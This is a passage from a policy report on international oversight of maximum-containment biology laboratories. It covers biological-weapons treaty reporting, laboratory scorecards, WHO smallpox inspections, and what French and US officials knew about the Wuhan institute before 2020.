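A state that does not publish its report still shares it with every other member through a password-protected website. US and Chinese officials can read each other's restricted reports, but journalists and independent scientists cannot read them. Of the 20 countries that file reports and have a working BSL-4 laboratory, only nine publish their reports. Koblentz argues that the other 11 would reveal little by publishing, since the laboratories are not secret and nearly all have websites.

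Officials with access to the reports often do not read them. At a workshop in late 2024, the secretariat polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare the reports. It found that 29% never looked at another country's report, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% (about four people) did so regularly. The sample was not representative, but people who prepare the reports should be among those most likely to read them.

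Nobody checks the contents of the reports, and Feakes told members that the secretariat has no mandate to review them or assess whether they are valid. His staff still noticed that some states send outdated forms or only a general statement, and that the cover sheet does not always match the forms behind it. Some mistakes are probably innocent, since officials in many countries have no legal power to demand information from other parts of their government, and 42% of those polled had done the job for only one or two years. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists doubts about completeness and accuracy, and a lack of analysis, among the reasons the system has fallen short of its promise.

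Feakes tells members that the CBM reports are not "declarations". In arms control, that word usually means a statement that a treaty requires and inspectors can check. The CBM reports are declarations only in the everyday sense that a state gives an account of itself.

A complete filing record has not prevented suspicion. Nine states, including the United States and Russia but not China, filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2023. Russia still accused the United States in 2022 of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. In Geneva, Russian diplomats complain that states do not report the military biological work they carry out in other countries, and they want a new form for it. Whatever its motive, the proposal shows that a suspicious government can always point to something the forms leave out.

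### The Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index

A country that volunteers for the WHO's Joint External Evaluation first assesses its own ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, goes through the evidence with officials and agrees with them on scores from 1 to 5.

Two of the scores concern biosafety and biosecurity. One measures whether a government-wide system covers human, animal and agricultural facilities, and the other measures training and practice in those facilities. The evaluators judge a national system, so a good score does not mean that they examined any particular BSL-4 laboratory.

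The United States had an evaluation in 2016. King's College London's table of international participation, from early 2023, shows none for China or Russia, two of the countries whose laboratories most worry Washington. Evaluations are voluntary, so a government that expects embarrassing results can choose not to request one, though governments may also decline for other reasons, such as a dislike of foreign scrutiny.

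The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, and its partners score 195 countries in the Global Health Security Index using public information, so they do not need a country's consent. The United States came first in the 2019 edition and then reported more deaths from COVID-19 than any other country. This is only a loose test of the index, because biosafety is a small part of it and a pandemic's toll depends on much besides preparation. But it is a reason not to treat a score for plans and institutions as a forecast of performance.

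### How the Global BioLabs scorecards work

The Global BioLabs scorecards deal with laboratories more directly. King's College London published them in 2023 for the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. They use 41 metrics: 18 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and five for dual-use research. The metrics draw partly on ISO 35001, the Joint External Evaluation and the Global Health Security Index.

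Most metrics are worth one point. On biosafety, for example, a country earns one point each for national rules on training, decontamination and incident reporting. Dual-use research is weighted differently, with a national law worth four of the ten points and oversight by a national body worth another three, or two if research funders do the reviewing. The researchers counted published laws, regulations and similar binding measures, but not official guidance.

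The researchers warn that the scores do not measure how rigorously a country applies its laws or whether its laboratories obey them. They therefore added a governance index, built from sources such as the World Bank and Transparency International, as a rough guide to whether a state can enforce its own rules. The index averages a country's percentile on each source, relative to all 27 countries. Each percentile is (*M* + 0.5*R*)/*Y* × 100, where *M* is the number of countries with a lower score, *R* the number with the same score (including the country itself) and *Y* the total. A country with six below it and no ties would get 6.5/27 × 100, or about 24.

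| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety (out of 20) | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Biosecurity (out of 18) | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Dual-use research (out of 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 48) | 42 | 33 | 27 |
| Governance index (0 to 100) | 60 | 25 | 9 |

The United States lost only one point on biosafety, because it has no national body in charge of it. China lost one point for lacking whistleblower protection that would cover laboratory staff, and another for taking part in too few international biosafety groups.

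### Near-equal scores that reassured nobody

By the time the scorecards appeared, US officials had spent three years asking whether a Chinese laboratory had caused the pandemic, and Chinese officials had replied by pointing at American ones. Neither government gave any sign that the scores had changed its mind, though a one-point difference in biosafety seems like it should have reassured both a little. This was a hard test, because nobody designed the scores to settle a dispute between two powers, but it is also where reassurance would have been most useful.

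This particular measure is partly to blame. Thirteen of the 27 countries scored 18, 19 or 20 for biosafety, so the scale barely separates them. Counting every metric equally also hides differences that matter to outsiders. A missing national agency may matter little if several other agencies do the work, but missing whistleblower protection could matter a great deal, because a technician's report may be the only way anyone abroad learns of an accident.

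Some of the biosecurity scores look odd. Germany has nine points out of 18, the same as Belarus and fewer than Russia, yet few of Germany's neighbours would worry more about its laboratories than about Russia's. Germany's score may be low partly because it is a federation and the scorecards leave out rules made below national level. They also leave out precautions that laboratories take beyond what the law requires.

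The dual-use scores do separate the two countries, with 5 for the United States and 0 for China. The United States earned no points for a national law, because it had none. Two of its points came from review by funding agencies, and one each from raising awareness, whistleblower protection and codes written by scientific bodies. China scored nothing for such codes, though its diplomats defend the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that King's College London recommends to every state. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting a reference to those guidelines from a draft agreement in Geneva, according to CBW Events' daily reports on the talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). US officials could take the scores as proof that China neglects oversight of risky research, but Chinese officials could object that the scoring favours American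 institutions.

Better scoring could correct much of this. The researchers could weight the metrics by importance, add regional rules and update the scores, which predate the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research. They could not correct the main weakness, which is that a careless state can publish a good law almost as easily as a careful one. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 20% chance that a country runs its laboratories badly, and that 95% of countries that run their laboratories well have a full set of biosafety laws, as do 85% of those that run them badly. Learning that the country has the laws lowers the official's estimate only to about 18%. These percentages are invented, but the estimate will change little whenever the two groups have the laws at similar rates.

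A low score is more informative than a high one. On the same assumptions, only 5% of well-run countries lack the laws, against 15% of badly run ones, so missing laws raise the estimated chance that a country is badly run from 20% to about 43%. India scored five out of 20 for biosafety while running two BSL-4 laboratories and planning four more. An Indian laboratory could still be excellent, but a neighbour would have good reason to ask how it is run. The scorecards are useful for finding countries that need better laws, which is how King's College London mainly uses them, but they are a poor way to reassure a rival about a country that already has the laws.

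Multiplying or blending the scores does not solve this problem, because the governance index contains no information about laboratories. China's governance score of 25 might seem to explain why its biosafety score of 18 failed to impress Washington, but Chinese officials could fairly object that their governance score is low because of their political system. A high governance score does not rule out faults such as a leaking drain in a laboratory, even in Sweden, which scores highest of the 27 countries.

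### In defence of declarations

Defenders of the yearly reports can answer that critics judge the reports by a standard they were never meant to meet. Members created them to reduce misunderstanding, which can arise even when a government is honest. If satellite pictures show a new building with large air filters, an entry on Form A can provide an innocent explanation before a rumour spreads. At the Geneva talks, Switzerland pointed out that nobody knows whether or when members will agree on verification, so the reports may be all they have for years to come.

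Compiling a report also has domestic benefits. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes that a government has to check that it knows of all the relevant activities under its control, and that ministries which seldom talk to each other have to do so. This matters for competence because a government cannot supervise a laboratory it does not know about. Even a government with strong reporting rules can struggle to say how many BSL-4 laboratories it has, as the conflicting US counts show.

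The best argument for declarations is that they commit a state to a version of the facts. If a state's annual list is false, a defector, a scientific paper or a satellite image may expose the omission, and the state would avoid being contradicted in this way if it reported nothing. The secretariat now holds more than 2,300 reports going back to 1987. After an accident, investigators could compare a state's earlier reports with what they find. Panama's delegate suggested that the reports could one day help decide where to send inspectors.

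How much this deters a state from lying depends on how closely other states check. If a state leaves a laboratory off its list and others have a 10% chance of noticing each year, the chance that they notice within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the ten-year chance is about 10%. The lower figure may be more accurate because so few officials read each other's reports, although intelligence agencies presumably read them more closely than the officials in the poll.

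Even then, the threat of exposure works mainly for facts that outsiders can see, such as whether a laboratory exists, who pays for it and what it publishes. Satellite images don't show worn seals or expired disinfectant. So the defence works for the existence and purpose of laboratories, but much less well for whether their staff run them safely. Adding questions about ISO 35001 or recent accidents to the form would narrow that gap only if somebody could go and check the answers.

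Smaller improvements are possible. Of the officials polled at the workshop, 77% said they would value discussing the reports together. Publishing the reports would let universities and journalists read some of those that governments neglect. However, CBW Events notes that asking for more detail could reduce the number of states that file.

Members disagree even about how the secretariat should summarise the reports. The secretariat now only counts which states have filed, and Switzerland wants it to compile facts from the reports as well. Iran wants any such summary to exclude open sources, which would prevent the secretariat from comparing a state's report with public information. The working group negotiating these changes decides by consensus and has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a conference of all members in 2027.

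## International inspection

WHO teams regularly inspect two of the world's 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories. One belongs to the CDC in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a state virology centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk in Russia. These two sites hold the only authorised stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox. They are exceptions to the common claim that nobody inspects BSL-4 laboratories internationally.

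An inspection is an on-site examination by people who do not answer to the operator. Inspectors can check things that readers of a declaration must take on trust, such as whether anyone maintains the filters. The smallpox visits are the best available evidence of how inspections work at a BSL-4 laboratory and why governments have not extended them to other BSL-4 laboratories.

### A smallpox inspection from start to finish

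In 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, passed resolution WHA60.1, which told the WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish the reports after "scientific and security redaction". Publication was the contentious point. Thailand wanted the reports released without redaction, according to the South-North Development Monitor, but the United States proposed allowing redaction, and its wording prevailed. The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had already described periodic WHO inspections of both sites and noted that the WHO held an inventory of their samples.

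WHO (2018) describes an inspection of the CDC by international experts in several fields from 8 to 12 May 2017. The team met the day before to review the protocol. Two people from VECTOR attended as observers so that the Russian side could see that the CDC was getting the same treatment. The observers did not attend the team's private discussions or the session where the team gave the CDC its results.

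The inspectors organised their work around CWA 15793, the forerunner of ISO 35001, but did not assess whether the CDC conformed to it, so the visit could not have led to a certificate. They covered 16 topics, including risk assessment, training, waste treatment, transport and security. They graded each problem by urgency:

- **Priority 1:** an improvement is advisable.
- **Priority 2:** the laboratory needs to fix the problem in good time.
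- **Priority 3:** the laboratory must act immediately.

The team spent one full day of the five inspecting the smallpox laboratory, its supporting machinery, the long-term sample store and the hospital unit where the CDC would isolate an infected worker. Only two of the inspectors could enter the store. The team also heard presentations, questioned staff and reviewed logbooks, committee minutes, training records and reports of accidents and near misses. The visit did not cover the CDC's other high-containment suites.

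The team found nothing that required immediate action. It listed three priority 2 problems and two priority 1 problems. It also reviewed 13 findings left over from earlier visits, closing nine and leaving four wholly or partly open. One open finding was that trainers had not always countersigned the training records that trainees had signed. Another was that the CDC's regular maintenance programme did not yet include the filters that protect door seals and pressure-monitoring tubes if the main containment fails.

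The inspectors check more than paperwork. An earlier team noticed that the connector joining the air hose to the protective suit kept trapping gloves, and by 2017 the CDC was replacing it. Drains had failed at Pirbright, and the 2017 team asked the CDC to review its decontamination procedures and make sure they covered the drain lines from equipment.

The team had limited power. It asked for the CDC's protocol for checking fumigation in the isolation hospital but did not receive it. It also closed a finding about radios for staff in noisy air-fed suits, although the CDC had not found a radio that met its security requirements. A closed finding can therefore mean that the laboratory looked for a solution but did not find one.

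After the visit, the CDC had 30 days from receiving the report to send the WHO an action plan. It would update a self-assessment form before the next visit. The next inspection team gives higher priority to problems that persist. The report mentions no penalty for ignoring them, and it states that the CDC remains responsible for safety. A committee of scientific advisers oversees the inspections and reports to the Assembly every year, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

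### What the visits miss

The WHO usually schedules a visit for the laboratory's annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the rooms. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that this lets inspectors into areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus. It also means that inspectors do not see anyone at work. The 2017 team observed no practical work. Instead, it chose a recording of staff moving samples out of the laboratory and compared it with the written procedure.

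An inspection during a shutdown gives inspectors little chance to check whether staff follow protocols day to day, and their conclusions depend on this. After an earlier visit to VECTOR, the inspectors judged that the centre could work safely with smallpox virus "provided that current protocols are strictly applied", according to UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency*.

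The visits are also less frequent than the resolution requires. The table, based on WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*, gives the month each visit ended.

| CDC, Atlanta | VECTOR, Koltsovo |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | December 2009 |
| May 2012 | October 2012 |
| May 2015 | December 2014 |
| May 2017 | October 2016 |
| May 2019 | February 2019 |
| May 2022 | October 2023 |
| May 2024 | November 2025 |
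| May 2026 | |

The average interval between inspections is about two and a half years at the CDC in Atlanta and slightly longer at VECTOR in Koltsovo. The pandemic probably explains much of the gaps that began in 2019, which lasted three years for the CDC and four years and eight months for VECTOR. A fault that begins at a random time and is caught at the next inspection goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is one year under the two-year rule, but it was two years and four months during VECTOR's gap.

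In September 2019, seven months after a WHO visit, a gas cylinder exploded at VECTOR while contractors were repairing a room on the fifth floor, and one of them suffered burns. *Esplosione in uno dei due labortatori al mondo con il virus del vaiolo* (Euronews, 2019) reports VECTOR's statement that nobody was handling biological material there and that the building's structure was undamaged. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the next WHO visit on the list was four years later. Routine visits do not give other governments a quick, independent check after an accident.

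Publication can be slow too. The report on the 2017 visit came out 11 months later. The report on the CDC's May 2022 inspection (WHO, 2024) has a 2024 reference number, which suggests a delay of well over a year. Readers also cannot tell what the redactions removed.

### Why both governments accept the visits

The World Health Assembly has long planned the eventual destruction of the remaining smallpox virus and does not consider either government that holds it to have an unconditional right to keep it. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised only the "temporary" retention of the stocks for further research. In 2011 US officials asked to keep them for at least five more years, while several countries, mainly developing ones, pushed for immediate destruction, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*.

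Regular inspection helps both governments answer critics who want the stocks destroyed. It is also reciprocal, since each side faces the same protocol and can send observers to the other's inspection. The burden on them is small because the visits cover a known site, the dates are agreed in advance and the published report is redacted. These motives are inferred from the terms of the arrangement, but they are consistent with how long it has lasted.

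The arrangement has continued despite serious disputes. WHO teams visited VECTOR in 2023 and 2025, after Russia accused the United States of weapons work in Ukraine. BirGün's *The political fault lines of public health* (2026) reports that the United States left the WHO in January 2026. The CDC still admitted a WHO team that April. WHO (2026) reports that the team found nothing requiring immediate correction and asked for another action plan.

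The visits have not built broader trust between the two governments. Inspectors can examine the declared store in Koltsovo, but they cannot establish that Russia has no smallpox virus elsewhere. A visit gives evidence that one site is run competently, but very little evidence about the government's intentions.

### Poliovirus facilities

Poliovirus is a second, partial exception. As vaccination eliminates the virus from the wild, laboratories and vaccine plants become the places it could return from. The WHO therefore asks countries to destroy stocks they do not need and to keep the rest in a limited number of "poliovirus-essential facilities".

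Each facility applies for certificates in stages. The first confirms that it is a suitable candidate, an interim certificate covers the period while it corrects shortcomings, and a full certificate confirms that it meets the WHO's containment plan. A national authority audits the facility, and an international commission then reviews the case and decides whether to endorse the certificate.

This scheme is weaker than a smallpox inspection because the auditors belong to the host country. It also applies mostly to vaccine plants and laboratories below BSL-4. But it covers dozens of facilities in many countries, and the international review makes it harder for a national authority to pass a poor facility unnoticed. Progress has been slow, and years after the scheme began, many facilities held only the first certificate.

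The plan also covers vaccination rates and sewage treatment in the surrounding area, which determine how far an escaped virus could spread. Past incidents suggest this is sensible. Garbuglia and colleagues note that a vaccine plant in Belgium released poliovirus into waste water in 2014. In the Netherlands in 2022, sewage monitoring near facilities that handle poliovirus detected the virus, and health officials traced it to an infected employee with no symptoms. Sewage tests run all year and do not depend on the operator's honesty, so they cover some of what a scheduled visit misses, but they work only for pathogens that people shed into sewage.

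### The visits of the 1990s

Britain, the United States and Russia tried a more intrusive kind of visit after the Cold War. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons programme. British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, including VECTOR. A researcher there let slip to David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the centre worked with smallpox virus. The official Soviet stock of the virus was then in Moscow and moved to VECTOR only in 1994.

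In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites, take samples and interview staff. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British sites in 1994.

The visits led to new disputes. Western experts saw equipment that they thought made sense only for weapons, and they did not believe their hosts' peaceful explanations. Russian experts visited a former Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to produce biological weapons, and its history gave them grounds for accusations of their own. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the process faded in the mid-1990s.

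Defenders of inspection can point out that the 1991 visit uncovered something important. But the three governments had no neutral body to assess the evidence and no agreed standard for what a peaceful site should look like, and each visiting team reported to its own government. The smallpox inspections have an international team, a shared protocol and a published grading scale. Their inspectors also answer narrower questions, such as whether a filter needs maintenance, which are easier to agree on than why a room was built.

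### The protocol abandoned in 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It had four main parts:

- **Declarations:** states would have to report certain facilities, including maximum-containment laboratories and biodefence sites.
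- **Routine visits:** a new international organisation would visit declared facilities chosen at random.
- **Clarification:** states could ask about a doubtful declaration, and a visit might follow.
- **Investigations:** inspectors could examine a suspected breach of the treaty.

The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons. The same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a state that was cheating could clean up before a visit or work at an undeclared site. Mahley also argued that visits would put biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. American drug companies had raised similar concerns.

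Supporters replied that inspections could be useful without proving a state's innocence. Declarations and visits would make cheating harder, since a state would have to keep its cover story consistent across records, equipment and staff. On secrecy, they pointed to "managed access", under which the host can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go as long as it tries to answer their questions another way. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had worked in commercial plants on similar terms since 1997.

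Meeting either US objection would have made the other harder to meet. Managed access protects secrets by limiting what inspectors see, which also makes violations easier to hide. The negotiators never found a balance that satisfied the United States, which at the end of 2001 proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

The protocol would have improved safety only slightly, even if members had adopted it. Its visitors would have checked whether declarations were accurate, which did not require testing seals or waste treatment. But it would have created a permanent body with the right to enter BSL-4 laboratories, and governments might later have given that body a safety role.

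### What states agreed after COVID-19

In May 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk management. It urges member states to strengthen their national rules and oversight and asks the WHO to support them. The resolution is not binding and gives the WHO no right to enter a laboratory.

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Once in force, it will bind the states that join it, but RAND found only two references in it to laboratory biological risk management. Both leave that work to national governments, and the agreement gives the WHO secretariat no power to dictate national law or policy. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of research on them.

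Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on their agenda in December 2022, when they set up a working group. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. The working group, which meets in Geneva, was still negotiating a draft in August 2026. Any inspection system would need the consent of every member, including Russia and the United States.

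The WHO can currently request information about a suspected laboratory accident but has no power to inspect the laboratory. A worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia died of severe pneumonia on 2 October 2026, and media reports suggested that she had caught plague in the laboratory. The next day, the WHO asked Russia for information under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting health emergencies. States are asked to respond within 24 hours, but Russia responded on 6 October, three days after the request, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO chief urges transparency amid Russia plague reports* (2026).

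Patnaik's *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia Put The International Health Regulations to Test* (2026) reports that Russia told the WHO it had placed about 200 contacts in quarantine. Russia denied that there had been any plague or any biosecurity incident at the laboratory. By 10 October the WHO had seen no evidence of further spread but still had no confirmed diagnosis, according to NDTV Profit's *Russian Lab Worker's Death* (2026). Russia's account may well be correct, but everything the WHO knew about the tests came from Russian authorities, even though WHO inspectors had spent six days at VECTOR less than a year earlier.

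### Proposals for a wider system

Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body to audit high-containment laboratories. The WHO could also extend its smallpox inspections to every BSL-4 laboratory, building on a method that two rival governments already accept. The International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, a network of national regulators, could also carry out inspections. Its members have relevant expertise, but they would be judging one another's work.

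RAND suggests a lighter arrangement, in which states would have to report laboratory accidents, much as they now report outbreaks, and could volunteer to have their laboratories assessed every other year. If the Assembly will not agree, RAND suggests expanding existing US programmes that help other countries secure dangerous materials. The programmes would then also count BSL-4 laboratories and promote good practice. This could start sooner, but governments that distrust the United States would be unlikely to take part.

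Peer review is the least demanding option. Several members of the Biological Weapons Convention have invited foreign experts to tour their facilities, as France did in 2013 and Georgia in 2018 at the Lugar Center, a laboratory built with US money. Networks of BSL-4 laboratories also exchange advice. Hosts choose whether to take part and what to show, so the laboratories that most need a visit may be less likely than others to arrange one.

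Nuclear safety offers a more developed model. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, states report on their power stations and question one another at regular review meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to examine a power station or a national regulator, but only by invitation. Plant operators also review one another through an association they founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and they keep the detailed results confidential so that staff will speak frankly.

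The IAEA's compulsory inspections account for nuclear material to check that a state is not diverting it to weapons. They do not assess whether reactors are safe. Even in the nuclear field, then, international safety reviews are mostly voluntary, and governments can fail to act on them. An IAEA team that visited Japan in 2007 recommended clarifying the roles of the country's nuclear regulators, but the government had not reformed them by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011.

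### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

Cost is a weak objection to inspecting BSL-4 laboratories but a strong one for BSL-3 laboratories, which are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of six visits each laboratory every two years, that each member spends ten working days per visit, including preparation and writing, and that a full-time inspector works 220 days a year. The laboratory counts are those given earlier by King's College London and by Muluneh and colleagues.

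| Laboratories covered | Number | Visits per year | Full-time inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating BSL-4 | 51 | about 26 | 7 |
| Operating BSL-4 and self-described BSL-3+ | 108 | 54 | 15 |
| All BSL-3 | 3,515 | about 1,760 | 480 |

The middle row looks like the best value because it would add the laboratories that do much of the research on avian influenza. Even three times the estimated staff, or 45 people, would be small for an international organisation. The harder problem might be finding enough people who understand BSL-4 engineering and do not already work for one of the laboratories.

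The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Some BSL-4 laboratories do defence research, and a detailed report on locks, alarms and sample stores could help a thief. The smallpox inspections deal with this by restricting access to the store and redacting the reports. Safety inspectors also need less information than weapons inspectors, because they can test an exhaust filter without learning what an experiment is for. A defence laboratory might still refuse inspection, and a redacted report will not satisfy a government that already suspects a cover-up.

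Sovereignty is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Governments resist giving foreigners a right to enter their laboratories, especially after an accident, when they have most to lose. China refused the laboratory audits that the WHO proposed in Wuhan. The World Health Assembly has leverage over smallpox because it can question whether the two countries that hold the virus should keep it at all. No country needs anyone's permission to keep Ebola virus, so an inspectorate would need some other way to persuade states to join.

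Research funders could encourage inspection by making it a condition of grants, and laboratories could refuse to share samples with uninspected partners. A voluntary scheme might also put more pressure on laboratories to join as it grew. Other states can infer almost nothing from a laboratory's refusal when only two of 51 receive international inspectors, but if 45 accepted regular visits, the remaining six would have to explain why they did not.

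## What other governments knew about the Wuhan laboratory before 2020

The Wuhan Institute of Virology belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. No international body had the job of inspecting it before the pandemic, so other governments learned about it informally. France helped design the institute's BSL-4 laboratory and trained some of the staff. The United States paid for some of the institute's research and sent officials to visit. Most of what the two governments learned concerned the BSL-4 laboratory, but the institute did most of its bat coronavirus research in other laboratories, at BSL-2 and BSL-3.

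### The French partnership

China wanted a BSL-4 laboratory after the 2003 SARS outbreak, and in 2004 France agreed to help build one. Laske and Massey trace the project for the news site Mediapart in *The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, drawing on French officials and documents. The agreement let France transfer equipment and know-how on certain conditions. China promised to strengthen its laws on holding, moving and importing dangerous microbes, using French rules as a guide. The safeguards also covered the inventory and inspection of virus strains. In 2006 the two governments also agreed to bring Chinese standards for the laboratory into line with international ones.

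France knew the Wuhan laboratory's design well, because the architects of France's BSL-4 laboratory in Lyon also designed the one in Wuhan and a French company, Clima Plus, handled the containment systems. A Chinese company did the main building work.

French defence and intelligence officials feared that the Chinese army would use the laboratory. Other officials doubted that China would run it safely. A civil servant who worked on the standards told Laske and Massey that most Chinese technical rules were compulsory on paper, but that this did not guarantee safety. The French team could not tell who enforced the rules or what the penalties were. When the team asked what France would do if China did not comply, its managers had no answer.

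The French industrialist Alain Mérieux, who co-chaired the joint steering committee from 2008 and was one of the laboratory's main supporters, also warned of a "serious biological accident" if it opened. The warning came in a complaint about French civil servants, who he said had planned the training of Chinese staff badly and had not finished analysing China's safety documents. A foreign ministry official largely agreed with him in an internal note in 2010.

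Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve opened the laboratory on 23 February 2017 and promised further cooperation. About 50 French scientists were to take part, and Inserm, the French medical research institute that runs the Lyon laboratory, would supervise them. Laske and Massey found that none took up a post in Wuhan. The steering committee, which was supposed to help choose research programmes and appraise them every year, had last met in June 2016.

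The plan may have been less ambitious than it sounded. Laske and Massey give its budget as €1 million over five years, while The Daily Signal's *France Warned US in 2015 About China's Wuhan Lab, Investigator Says* (2021) gives €1 million a year. Split among 50 scientists, that is €4,000 or €20,000 each per year. Neither amount would cover a researcher's salary, so most of the 50 would probably have come for short visits unless their employers paid them.

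French officials disagree about who ended the cooperation. Roselyne Bachelot, a former health minister, said that China might have excluded the French or that France might have lost interest. France certainly chose to limit some of the cooperation. Yves Lévy, the head of Inserm, refused to approve new technical support because France could no longer monitor the laboratory, and French authorities turned down repeated Chinese requests for virus samples from Lyon. Refusing the samples was a reasonable precaution against misuse, but with fewer joint projects, fewer French scientists had a reason to be at the laboratory.

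Hervé Raoul, the director of the Lyon laboratory, had as much access to the Wuhan laboratory as any foreigner. He visited it several times and thought it seemed well designed, but he never saw it in operation. He also held a seat on a scientific council at the Wuhan institute that, as far as he knew, never met. The Institut Pasteur, another French research body, had also hoped for closer ties, and in 2016 it announced a four-year group to support joint research with the institute. A senior figure at the Institut Pasteur later told Laske and Massey that the organization never knew what went on in the BSL-4 laboratory.

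### Accreditation and the first months of operation

The builders finished the laboratory in January 2015. The China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment accredited it in February 2017, according to *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing. The embassy considered the two-year wait normal for such a facility. Inserm had no part in the decision, and one French civil servant said that France lost all control once certification passed to the Chinese authorities. The WHO has no certification scheme for BSL-4 laboratories, although Mérieux had written in his complaint as if it would also have to certify this one.

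Besides accreditation, the institute needed permission from China's health commission for each pathogen it wanted to work with. By January 2018 it had permission for three viruses: Ebola, Nipah and a strain of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. The permission for Ebola was of no use because the government would not let the institute import the virus.

Ping Chen, who worked in Beijing for the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, toured the laboratory in about October 2017. In *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*, she wrote that her guide, a trained technician, told her the staff had to learn everything from scratch because China had never had such a laboratory. They relied on colleagues who had worked in BSL-4 laboratories abroad. Chen concluded that the staff needed more training.

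She also noted that the French laboratory did not teach them how to operate the building. This is consistent with Raoul's account, in which Inserm taught nine Chinese researchers good working practice in Lyon, each for three weeks. Six of them trained in 2009, eight years before the laboratory opened. The two main laboratory rooms in Wuhan held four people each, so nine people were only enough for one full shift. In its magazine, Inserm (2017) said the laboratory should start gradually, with less dangerous pathogens. Raoul cited the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus in England as a reason for this caution.

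### The embassy cables of 2018

The embassy sent its cable to Washington on 19 January 2018. It repeats so many details from Chen's notes that the drafters probably used them. They reported a "serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators" needed to operate the laboratory safely. They presented the shortage mainly as a limit on how much research the institute could do, and described China's unclear rules on which viruses it could study as another limit.

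The embassy also used the cable to argue for more American involvement. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, which has its own BSL-4 laboratory, was reportedly helping to train the technicians. The embassy wrote that this collaboration might ease the shortage and that the institute would welcome more help from the United States and international organisations. It sent the cable at routine priority, which suggests that its staff did not see the new laboratory's need for trained people as an emergency.

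US officials visited again in late March, and the consulate in Wuhan sent a second cable in April. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists the cable's title as "China Virus Institute Welcomes More U.S. Cooperation on Global Health Security". According to the South China Morning Post, the consulate treated the shortage of trained staff as an opportunity to exchange experts.

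A Washington Post columnist obtained the first cable in April 2020. *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (2020) described it as a warning that the institute's work on bat coronaviruses risked a new SARS-like pandemic. In the text that the State Department released that July, the embassy gave a narrower warning about the viruses themselves. It wrote that some bat coronaviruses could probably infect people directly, which made it important to keep monitoring bats and studying the viruses. The column also reported that the US government gave the institute no extra help in response to the cables.

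The released version had passages blacked out, so readers could not tell what the embassy had meant. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know later obtained the full text through a lawsuit. According to its *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning*, the embassy had written in the hidden passages that China would probably need more foreign technical help to run the laboratory. It had also written that the health commission had refused, without giving a reason, to let Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, use the BSL-4 laboratory for work on SARS. The group quotes no sentence predicting a pandemic.

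CNN (2020) reported that the leaked contents of the cables had contributed to unproven allegations that the virus escaped from the laboratory. The cables are weak evidence of an escape, because the shortage was in a laboratory that had permission to work with three viruses, none of them a coronavirus, and the embassy did not describe an accident. They are stronger evidence that, two years before the pandemic, US officials knew of a competence problem at a foreign laboratory and had no procedure for following it up.

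### What US grants required

US agencies had also helped pay for the institute's bat research. The embassy noted that a five-year study of bats in Yunnan province had support from Chinese funders, NIH and USAID, the US foreign aid agency. Most of the NIH money came through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. NIAID gave EcoHealth a five-year grant in 2014, and EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the institute.

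This arrangement put an intermediary between the funder and the laboratory. Federal rules required EcoHealth to monitor the institute's work and send NIH yearly progress reports. They also gave NIH and federal auditors the right to see records connected with the grant. But NIH deferred to China on safety. Under NIH's guidelines on genetically modified material, researchers abroad were to follow the host country's rules if there were any.

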